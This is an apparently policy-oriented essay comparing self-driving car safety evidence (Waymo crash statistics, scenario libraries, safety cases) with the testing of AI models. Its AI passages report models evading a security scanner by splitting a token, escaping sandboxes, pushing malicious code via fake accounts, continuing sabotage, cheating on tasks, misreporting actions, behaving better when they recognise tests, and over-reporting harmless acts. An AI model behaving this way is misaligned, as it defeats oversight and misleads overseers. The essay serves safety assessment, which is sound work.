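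A hospital and its supplier could run a comparable test on the booking assistant. They would first write down which requests belong to its domain. Outside attackers, paid for each success, would then spend several weeks trying to get forbidden help through every route to the model. Meanwhile, patients and clerks would send ordinary messages and simulated emergencies. The testers would publish the share of attacks that worked and the share of legitimate messages that the assistant wrongly refused, and would repeat the test after each update to the model.

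A modest pass mark would be the engineers' lowest grade for a safety function, which allows at most one failure in ten demands. If ordinary products met it without refusing many patients, supporters of stated uses could claim that a general-purpose model's domain has a practical effect. If skilled attackers kept getting past the restrictions wherever a product accepts free text, the underlying model's dangerous abilities would matter for every product built on it, however carefully the maker had described its use. The results so far point towards the second outcome for the most skilled attackers, but there is much less evidence about everyone else.

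## Does a record of safe use prove safety?

A company that cannot show that its limits will hold may point to its record of safe use instead. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. How much a record like this proves depends on how rare the harm is and whether anyone would have noticed it.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose the campus shuttle has driven 50,000 miles without injuring anyone. If its chance of injuring someone is *p* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles in a row without an injury is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*). That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A shuttle that injures people more often than 3/*n* per mile would have less than a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without an injury. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the injury rate.

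For 50,000 miles, the bound is 60 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8. The shuttle's record therefore does not rule out that it is almost 16 times as dangerous as those drivers. California's requirement of 50,000 driverless test miles can supply only a small part of the evidence for a safety case.

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives *n* = 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

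A record of 275 million miles would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement takes billions of miles, because the number of deaths also varies by chance. Over five billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and cars that are 20% safer would cause about 43. But a count that averages 43 typically varies by six or seven in either direction (its square root), so a difference of 11 is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. The safer cars would have only an even chance of showing their improvement over that distance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that raising the chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles. For a 5% improvement, it would take 215 billion, since halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance needed.

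### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its crash record for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and compares it with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its researchers base that estimate on police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. They also raise the human figure for injuries, because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. They make no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was inside or outside the car.

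| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts are derived from Waymo's rounded percentages, and the intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because it is based on only three crashes. Even at the end of that interval least favorable to Waymo, its cars had less than a sixth of the serious crashes expected of human drivers.

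In a peer-reviewed paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo first applied the method to 7.14 million miles driven up to October 2023. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers. A second peer-reviewed paper covered 56.7 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has also done an independent study. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.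 For crashes with injuries, the overall reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. Even if there had been no deaths in 271 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above RAND's rate for human drivers. RAND's rate is also a poor match, since it covers the whole country, including freeways and motorcycles.

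However, the answer may not be far off if the cars are much safer than human drivers. Two deaths or fewer in 578 million miles would put the cars' death rate below RAND's figure with 95% confidence. A fleet with a death rate 80% below human drivers' would have about an 87% chance of achieving this. In June 2026 Waymo had reported 220 million miles up to the end of March, and it was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would reach 578 million around the start of 2028.

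### Objections to the record

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, although each update changes how the cars drive. Waymo says that separating the versions would leave too few miles for statistics, and that most of the miles are recent. The results have been steady, with 85% fewer injury crashes in the 2023 data and 82% fewer now. These steady results are good evidence that Waymo's process for making updates works, but weaker evidence about the next update, because one mistake can affect every car, as in the recall over flooded roads.

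A safety record also covers only the roads where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised this concern about the data on Waymo, which cover only urban roads that the company has already mapped. The data exclude freeways, so they could not have revealed the cars' trouble with construction zones there.

New cities raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because it had none in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta record is already stronger evidence for crashes causing injuries of any severity, with about 7 where human drivers would have had 56.

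Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to comparing Waymo with human drivers as a group, because that group includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would also like a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo's study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for human drivers of the newest cars. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers.

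Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but its crash reports are public, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, is the best reply to concerns about that interest, though it too relied on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Rise of the machines* adds that reading crash reports one by one will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

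Even an accurate average can leave out something unacceptable. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), part of a discussion of the RAND report, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues that it also matters whether risk moves from one group of people to another and whether a car drives negligently. The Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses may not have injured anyone, but few parents would accept such driving for that reason.

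Waymo uses its safety case to judge, before each release, whether its cars are safe enough. It uses the crash data afterwards to check whether that judgement was sound, and doesn't offer the record as proof that the cars are safe enough.

### From miles to requests

A developer can count requests much as Waymo counts miles. Suppose it draws a million requests at random from a chatbot's traffic and finds no harmful answers. The 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is then about three per million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the traffic of deployed models at billions of requests a day. At one billion a day, the clean sample is compatible with up to 3,000 harmful answers a day.

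To bring the bound down to one a day, the developer would have to examine three billion answers without finding a harmful one. No staff could read that many, so the developer would need another model to check them. If that model raised a false alarm once in 10,000 answers, people would still have to investigate 300,000 false alarms.

Requests also vary far more than miles on city streets. In the earlier example, ten million requests included 100 serious attempts to get help with a weapon. A random sample of a million would contain about ten of them. If the model refused all ten, the upper bound on how often it helps would still be 26%, so the sample would provide almost no evidence about the requests that matter most. Attackers also look for wording that works and reuse it when they find it, so their requests are not random.

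Much of the harm happens where the developer can't see it. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report. But if the hospital's assistant offers a man with chest pain a late appointment and he dies at home, the developer may never hear of it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to find unknown failures from users' responses. This should work well when the assistant has failed the user, but less well for misuse, because a phisher who got a good email has no reason to complain.

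Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, so failures occur in clusters once someone publishes a jailbreak. Even a million requests handled without failure before the jailbreak appeared would be weak evidence that the model is safe afterward.

A record of safe use has to start over with each new model. OpenAI released several models between August 2025 and March 2026, and GPT-5.1 had a new fault that the company calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. A clean record for GPT-5 would not have revealed this fault. Waymo also changes its software, but its crash rates have stayed similar from one version to the next, and developers of AI models can't yet point to a comparable public record.

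### Forecasting from the worst requests in a sample

Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from a sample than whether it contained a failure. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer if the model responds to it many times. A request that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 still has a small chance of producing a harmful answer, but an ordinary test will almost certainly miss it.

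They found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of requests increases. If *p* is the probability for the worst request, −ln *p* shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. The developer can therefore predict harmful answers before observing any. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in their sample.

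The researchers tested the method on Claude models of the time, using computer-written requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an ordinary test of 900 requests might have shown no failures at all.

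The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the sample. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, 1,000 times greater than the largest tested. Jones and colleagues also assume that real requests resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Their method therefore helps estimate the risk from a deployment's size, but is much less useful for estimating the risk from inventive attackers.

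### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its test requests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took people's conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations in the same way to check their predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

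When the frequency of a forbidden kind of content, such as sexual content, changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. The median error in the predicted frequencies was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The replay also largely avoided the problem of models recognising a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones, but it recognised nearly all the traditional evaluations.

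But for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. The replay did better mainly in categories where the frequency changed a lot, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and then found in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering may solve much of the problem.

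The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The dataset excluded business customers, other companies' products built on the models, and any conversation with an attached file, so it would not have included conversations with the hospital's assistant. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that rate could occur nearly 5,000 times a day.

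Outsiders can do something similar with public data, though less well. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Their predictions of how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs were usually within about a factor of three of the real frequency. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds most closely connected to agents and tools than for the rest. An independent auditor could therefore use public data to make a rough check of a chatbot today, but not of an agent.

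### Learning from a gradual release

The remaining option is to release a system gradually and learn from what goes wrong. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. OpenAI defends the same approach for AI in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026).

OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model did things that earlier tests had not revealed. For example, when a security scanner blocked it from using an access token, it split the token in two so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, then rejoined the pieces later. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each action separately.

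OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the model doesn't always misbehave again in a replay. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks, but that is a short record from a small group of users. In the same month, agents in one of OpenAI's own tests broke into Hugging Face.

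The 3/*n* rule helps to show when gradual release makes sense. After *n* requests without harm, the developer can expect at most about three harmful events in the next *n*, or 30 if it increases traffic tenfold. A company can reasonably risk three wrong refund promises to discover a fault in its chatbot, but gradual release is not acceptable when the three harmful events could be epidemics.

The developer must also be able to undo the damage. In another of OpenAI's incidents, the long-running model found a way out of its sandbox and posted its solution to a programming contest on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it to make their own entries faster. That was the only result, but if the model had published instructions for a weapon, closing the page would have come too late.

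### Harms that counting can and cannot reach

A record of use can show how often a harm occurs if the harm is common enough to appear in the record and somebody will notice it. For cars, such harms include injury crashes, and Waymo's record on city streets is strong evidence about them. For AI models, they include invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. For these harms, a record of use can support a product's safety case, as long as the product, its users and the underlying model don't change too much.

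A record of safe use is almost worthless as proof that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues' limit is a one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year, and showing from the record alone that a model meets it would take 30 million years without a catastrophe. A model that was only faking good behaviour would also have a clean record. Researchers who want to test the model itself are right that developers need other evidence about these dangers.

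For ordinary harms, developers could settle much of the argument by publishing a forecast before each release of how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. An independent body would then measure the actual rates in a random sample of real use, including use by business customers and agents. If the forecasts stayed within a factor of two over several releases, including one that introduced a new fault, one model's record would be useful evidence about the next. Another 21-fold error would suggest that each new model still needs its own record.

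## Do test scenarios cover what happens in use?

Carmakers can test how a car responds when a child runs out from behind a parked van by staging the scene with a mannequin, or simulating it thousands of times, before anyone rides in the car. Such tests can reveal dangers too rare to show up in records of use, if someone has thought of the right situations to test. Developers of AI models also have to think of the right situations, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in use.

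### From one sentence to thousands of test cases

Many scenario libraries use three levels of detail, which Till Menzel and his colleagues proposed in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario describes a situation in words. A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, such as speed or distance. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, so engineers can run it. It becomes a test case once they add a pass/fail criterion, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020).

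Germany's PEGASUS project, which worked on automated highway driving, used these levels and also divided the description of a scene into six layers. For a car cutting in on a highway, the layers might read:

| Layer | Cut-in scenario |
| --- | --- |
| Road | Straight, two lanes in each direction |
| Signs and barriers | Speed limit of 120 km/h, guard rail on the left |
| Temporary changes | No roadworks |
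| Moving objects | The automated car in the left lane; a slower car pulls out in front of it from the right lane |
| Weather and light | Dry, daylight |
| Digital information | No warnings from other vehicles or the road operator |

To turn this into a logical scenario, engineers might choose four parameters:

- the automated car's speed, from 80 to 110 km/h in steps of 5 (7 values)
- how much slower the other car is, from 0 to 40 km/h in steps of 5 (9 values)
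- the gap when it crosses the line, from 5 to 50 metres in steps of 5 (10 values)
- how long it takes to change lanes, from 2 to 6 seconds in steps of 1 (5 values)

That makes 7 × 9 × 10 × 5 = 3,150 concrete scenarios. Halving every step raises the number to 37,791. Also allowing for two road surfaces, three kinds of light and four types of vehicle raises it to about 900,000, all from one sentence about a car cutting in. Engineers call this growth the parameter explosion.

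Most of those cases are uninformative. If the other car holds its speed, the automated car has to brake at a rate of at least

*a* = Δ*v*² / 2(*g* − Δ*v* · *t*),

where Δ*v* is the difference in speed, *g* the gap and *t* the reaction time. Suppose the other car is 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) slower and the automated car reacts in 0.75 seconds. At a gap of 50 metres, it needs to brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, which almost any software could manage. At 5 metres, it hits the other car before it can react. At 20 metres, it has to brake hard, at 5.3 metres per second squared, so cases around that distance are the ones that separate good software from bad.

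ISO 34502, the international standard for this kind of testing, allows two pass marks. A maker can set a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour, or require the car to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver would have prevented.

### How the ODD selects the scenarios

The ODD determines which of these cases belong in the library. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) applies the same levels of detail to the ODD, which can start as a description in words and later include parameters and ranges. If a car may use only roads with a limit of 50 km/h, none of the 3,150 highway cases belong in the library. If its ODD includes rain, the engineers have to repeat the relevant cases on a wet road.

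Engineers can then ask how much of the ODD their scenario library covers. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) tests measures of coverage on more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, taken from recorded highway traffic. Coverage reached 100% under certain conditions, and in other cases the measures showed which data were missing. But full coverage of ten categories doesn't show that ten are enough, and the paper leaves completeness to future research. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) partly addresses this by listing combinations of features that could occur but haven't yet appeared in any test drive.

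A single coverage score can obscure a weakness in one area. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rates tools that write driving scenarios from 0.10 to 1.00 on each of six aspects of the ODD, then averages the ratings. A tool with full marks on five aspects and the lowest mark for pedestrians and cyclists would still score 0.85.

Organisations can also exchange test scenarios through Safety Pool, a database run by the company Deepen AI and WMG at the University of Warwick, and test their systems against them. If one company shares a scenario based on a near miss, its competitors can check how their own systems handle it.

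### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests Waymo ran before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In each test, another road user did something surprising and the car had to avoid a collision.

Waymo started from its library of test scenarios for the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona. It dropped roundabouts, which the new ODD excluded, and added crossings with light rail tracks. Its staff compared the list with national crash databases, video of ordinary drivers' crashes and near misses, and recordings from Waymo's own cars. The recordings showed that groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler, so the staff created scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road. In another scenario,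 a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. The staff acted out many of these scenes on a closed track, using mannequins where people would have been in danger, and fed the sensor data to each new version of the software in simulation. Because the ODD included light fog, they ran the whole set again with simulated fog.

The reference driver is a computer model of an unimpaired person who is watching the conflict. No real driver is always so attentive. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it had to respond to another road user's mistake. It also has an advantage over people because the simulation runs braking and swerving to either side, then counts whichever works best.

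Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, its software had to have no more collisions than the reference driver, and no more collisions likely to injure someone seriously. The same two limits applied to all conflicts with vehicles combined, and to all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists combined. A collision counted as likely to cause serious injury if the predicted chance was at least 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for an adult. The grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with pedestrians.

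The software passed on both measures across more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues report that it passed but not how many collisions occurred, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly it passed. The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the result can't be used to predict a crash rate.

Waymo reviewed 419 events in which a safety driver had taken over during road tests and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided. Its scenario library contained nothing similar to 106 of them (25%), many of which involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but its specialists had overlooked them despite having years of data and a written ODD. Even a complete library of surprising road users would not have revealed Waymo's later trouble with closed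 freeway lanes.

### Tests for AI models

Developers of general-purpose models also have large collections of tests, but they mostly choose tests to cover particular threats. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, and hacking, with test sets such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Other tests measure how the model handles requests involving the usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

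Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. AISI tested whether Claude models would sabotage safety research, and none did so unprompted. When the testers presented the models with sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did.

Red teams add situations that nobody wrote down beforehand, and developers increasingly automate this work. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a short instruction, such as to test whether a model will report wrongdoing by its employer. An auditor model then simulates the user and the software tools, and another model scores the conversation. In a pilot with 111 instructions and 14 models, some models tried to report companies for harmless acts such as putting sugar in sweets. Bloom, which Anthropic released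 two months later, starts from a description of one behaviour and writes many different situations that might bring it out. This resembles turning a functional scenario into concrete ones, but without first defining ranges.

The results also depend on how testers count them. An auditor model can go back to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else, so one scenario may have several branches. Suppose a scenario has three branches. In the first two, the model under test remarks that it is being tested, and the auditor abandons both. In the last, the model makes no such remark. The rate of such remarks is 0% if testers count only the last branch, 67% if they average over all three, and 100% if they count a scenario when any of its branches contains one.

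| For a self-driving car | For a general-purpose model |
| --- | --- |
| An ODD from which to derive scenarios | Lists of threats and forbidden uses |
| Parameters with ranges | Wordings, roles and tools, mostly without a scale |
| Measures of how much of the ODD the tests cover | No agreed measure |
| Crash databases and video of near misses | Developers' private logs and scattered public reports |
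| An attentive human driver as the reference | Human experts for some skills, but no obvious reference for honesty |

Testers can fill some of these gaps when a product has a stated use. The hospital could test its booking assistant with 30 emergency symptoms in five languages, with each symptom mentioned directly, indirectly or in passing, at the beginning, middle or end of a conversation. That gives 30 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 cases, and the hospital could report which combinations it had tried.

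A grid of driving tests is informative because its values lie on a scale, so a car that avoids a collision at gaps of 15 and 25 metres will usually avoid one at 20. Language has no such scale. An assistant that recognises "chest pain" and "a tight chest" may still miss "an elephant sitting on me". Testers therefore can't safely infer how it will handle the messages they haven't tried, and 1,350 successes are weaker evidence about untested messages than they would be about untested gaps.

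Crash databases are perhaps the easiest of the missing parts to create. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four, which is a good reason for more than one party to search. But these are one company's transcripts, many of them from tests and training, and outsiders can't use them the way Waymo's staff used police crash records.

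### A test that the system can recognise

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and may then behave differently in tests than in use. Waymo's software doesn't detect when it is on a test track and brake harder for mannequins there. Volkswagen's diesel cars did detect emissions tests and cut their exhaust fumes only during them, but engineers had deliberately written the software to do this.

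Some models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that a model may use this ability to look less capable than it is or to appear safer and more cooperative. In a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research said the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by trial and error. Some models searched for the script that would grade them.

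In December 2026, AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*; Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

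Testers usually discover such suspicions by reading what a model writes while it works on a task, but AISI found that this writing is becoming less informative. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular thoughts when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

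### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model could suspect that it is being tested and still behave the same way. Anthropic asks for this in Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave.

The clearest evidence that test scenarios do not cover what happens in use comes from a small experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had also cheated much less than other models across a wider set of such tasks, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grading system. The author calls the results very tentative, and the task was artificial, but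 the size of the drop for Fable 5.2 is hard to attribute to chance.

Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to put pressure on its developer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.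 They therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes that no real people are involved.

Newer models behaved better in this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models had better training or were more aware of being evaluated. The test results alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

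Anthropic publishes a measure of evaluation awareness. Investigators with access to a model's internal activity judge whether it treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. They found this in 43% of the transcripts from automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. AISI's figure of 96% is higher partly because it counts any run in which the model considered that it might be in a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection seems fair, especially since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that awareness is more widespread than the company believes as a limitation of its own argument.

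The size of the effect matters because more tests can't correct it. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 7% when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of the developer's runs. The developer will then measure a cheating rate of 0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34%, or about 8%. If the model suspects nothing in ordinary use, the rate there will be more than four times as high. More runs would make the developer's estimate more precise but no closer to 34%. Waymo could fill the gaps in its library by adding 106 scenarios, but adding scenarios wouldn't correct this error.

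### Disguising the test, or looking inside

More realistic tests are harder for models to detect, but testers have to keep improving them because more capable models can detect smaller inconsistencies. Inconsistent data or implausible replies from software tools can reveal a test, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes. In January 2026 Anthropic added a check to Petri that discourages the auditor model from taking unrealistic steps. Realistic tests may also teach models that convincing surroundings are often fake, and Mythos 5 reasoned this way about a real developer.

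Developers can instead take test material from real use. OpenAI did this by replaying old conversations, which its model rarely identified as tests. This works best for ordinary conversations, because few real ones give a model an opportunity to take over a power station, and invented ones may look artificial.

A third group of researchers wants to look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals to deal with test awareness that the model doesn't put into words. In an example from *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Mythos acted as though it were being tested, but its written reasoning showed no trace of this. Testers with access can read the model's internal activity, and can also weaken the part associated with being tested to see whether the model starts to misbehave. Testers have used this technique, known as steering,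 on Mythos Preview. But steering may change other things too, so if the model then misbehaves, testers can't easily tell whether the model stopped suspecting a test or the steering damaged its judgement.

### Measuring the gap

Developers could measure their coverage much as Waymo did when it found that its library covered 75% of the events it reviewed. After each release, an independent body would collect a year's serious incidents and check how many resembled something the developer had tested beforehand. A share similar to Waymo's, rising with each release, would show that developers can build a representative library without an ODD. If most incidents resembled nothing in the tests, Khlaaf's argument for stating the use first would look much stronger.

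To check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, testers could run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, steer the model towards and away from treating them as a test, and compare the results with matched samples of real use. Large effects need few runs. About 30 runs per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in how often a behaviour occurs from 34% to 7%. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 per condition, which is still feasible for an automated test. If several models in a row behaved the same under all these conditions, developers could reasonably rely on ordinary tests even if the models recognised them. Until then, a good result is weak evidence of how a model will behave in use if the model shows signs of recognising the test, though a bad result should still count.

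## Does the safety case keep its force when applied to AI models?

A written domain, a driving record and a set of tests each leave gaps, so a maker still has to explain why the system as a whole is safe enough. Carmakers do this in a safety case, and developers of frontier models have recently adopted the term and part of the procedure. The most important test of a safety case is whether it could ever lead a company to stop.

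### What a carmaker has to argue

The American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, in 2020. The standard requires the maker to state its claims, argue for them and attach its evidence, but sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular tests. It includes long lists of topics to address, such as sensor faults, machine learning, maintenance and people who behave oddly around the vehicle. It also lists pitfalls, or lines of reasoning that have misled engineers before.

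The maker must attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to its claims and keep checking them after release. For example, the campus shuttle's maker claims that it detects people early enough to stop. At 25 mph, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 21 metres to stop. An indicator could count how often the software first detects a pedestrian in plain view from less than 21 metres away. If the safety case allows this once in 100,000 encounters and the logs record four in the same number, the claim is very probably false, even though nobody has been hurt. The maker then has to fix the shuttle or revise the argument for its safety.

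Waymo described its safety case method in March 2023, in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Francesca Favarò and colleagues. The top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Below it, Waymo groups hazards by source: the car's architecture, such as a failed sensor; its behaviour, such as driving into a closed lane with every part working; and the running of the service, such as a passenger opening a door into traffic. The company checks the case against its crash data after each release. It also assesses the case's credibility by examining whether the argument is coherent and the evidence is sound.

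UL 4600 calls for an assessor who is independent of the design team, though the assessor may work for the same company. California's regulators can now examine the safety case too. Waymo has published its method but not the full case, so the public can't look up what it claimed about construction zones. But the recalls and the freeway ban are public, and they show that Waymo's judgement about closed lanes was wrong more than once.

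### Three developers' versions

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

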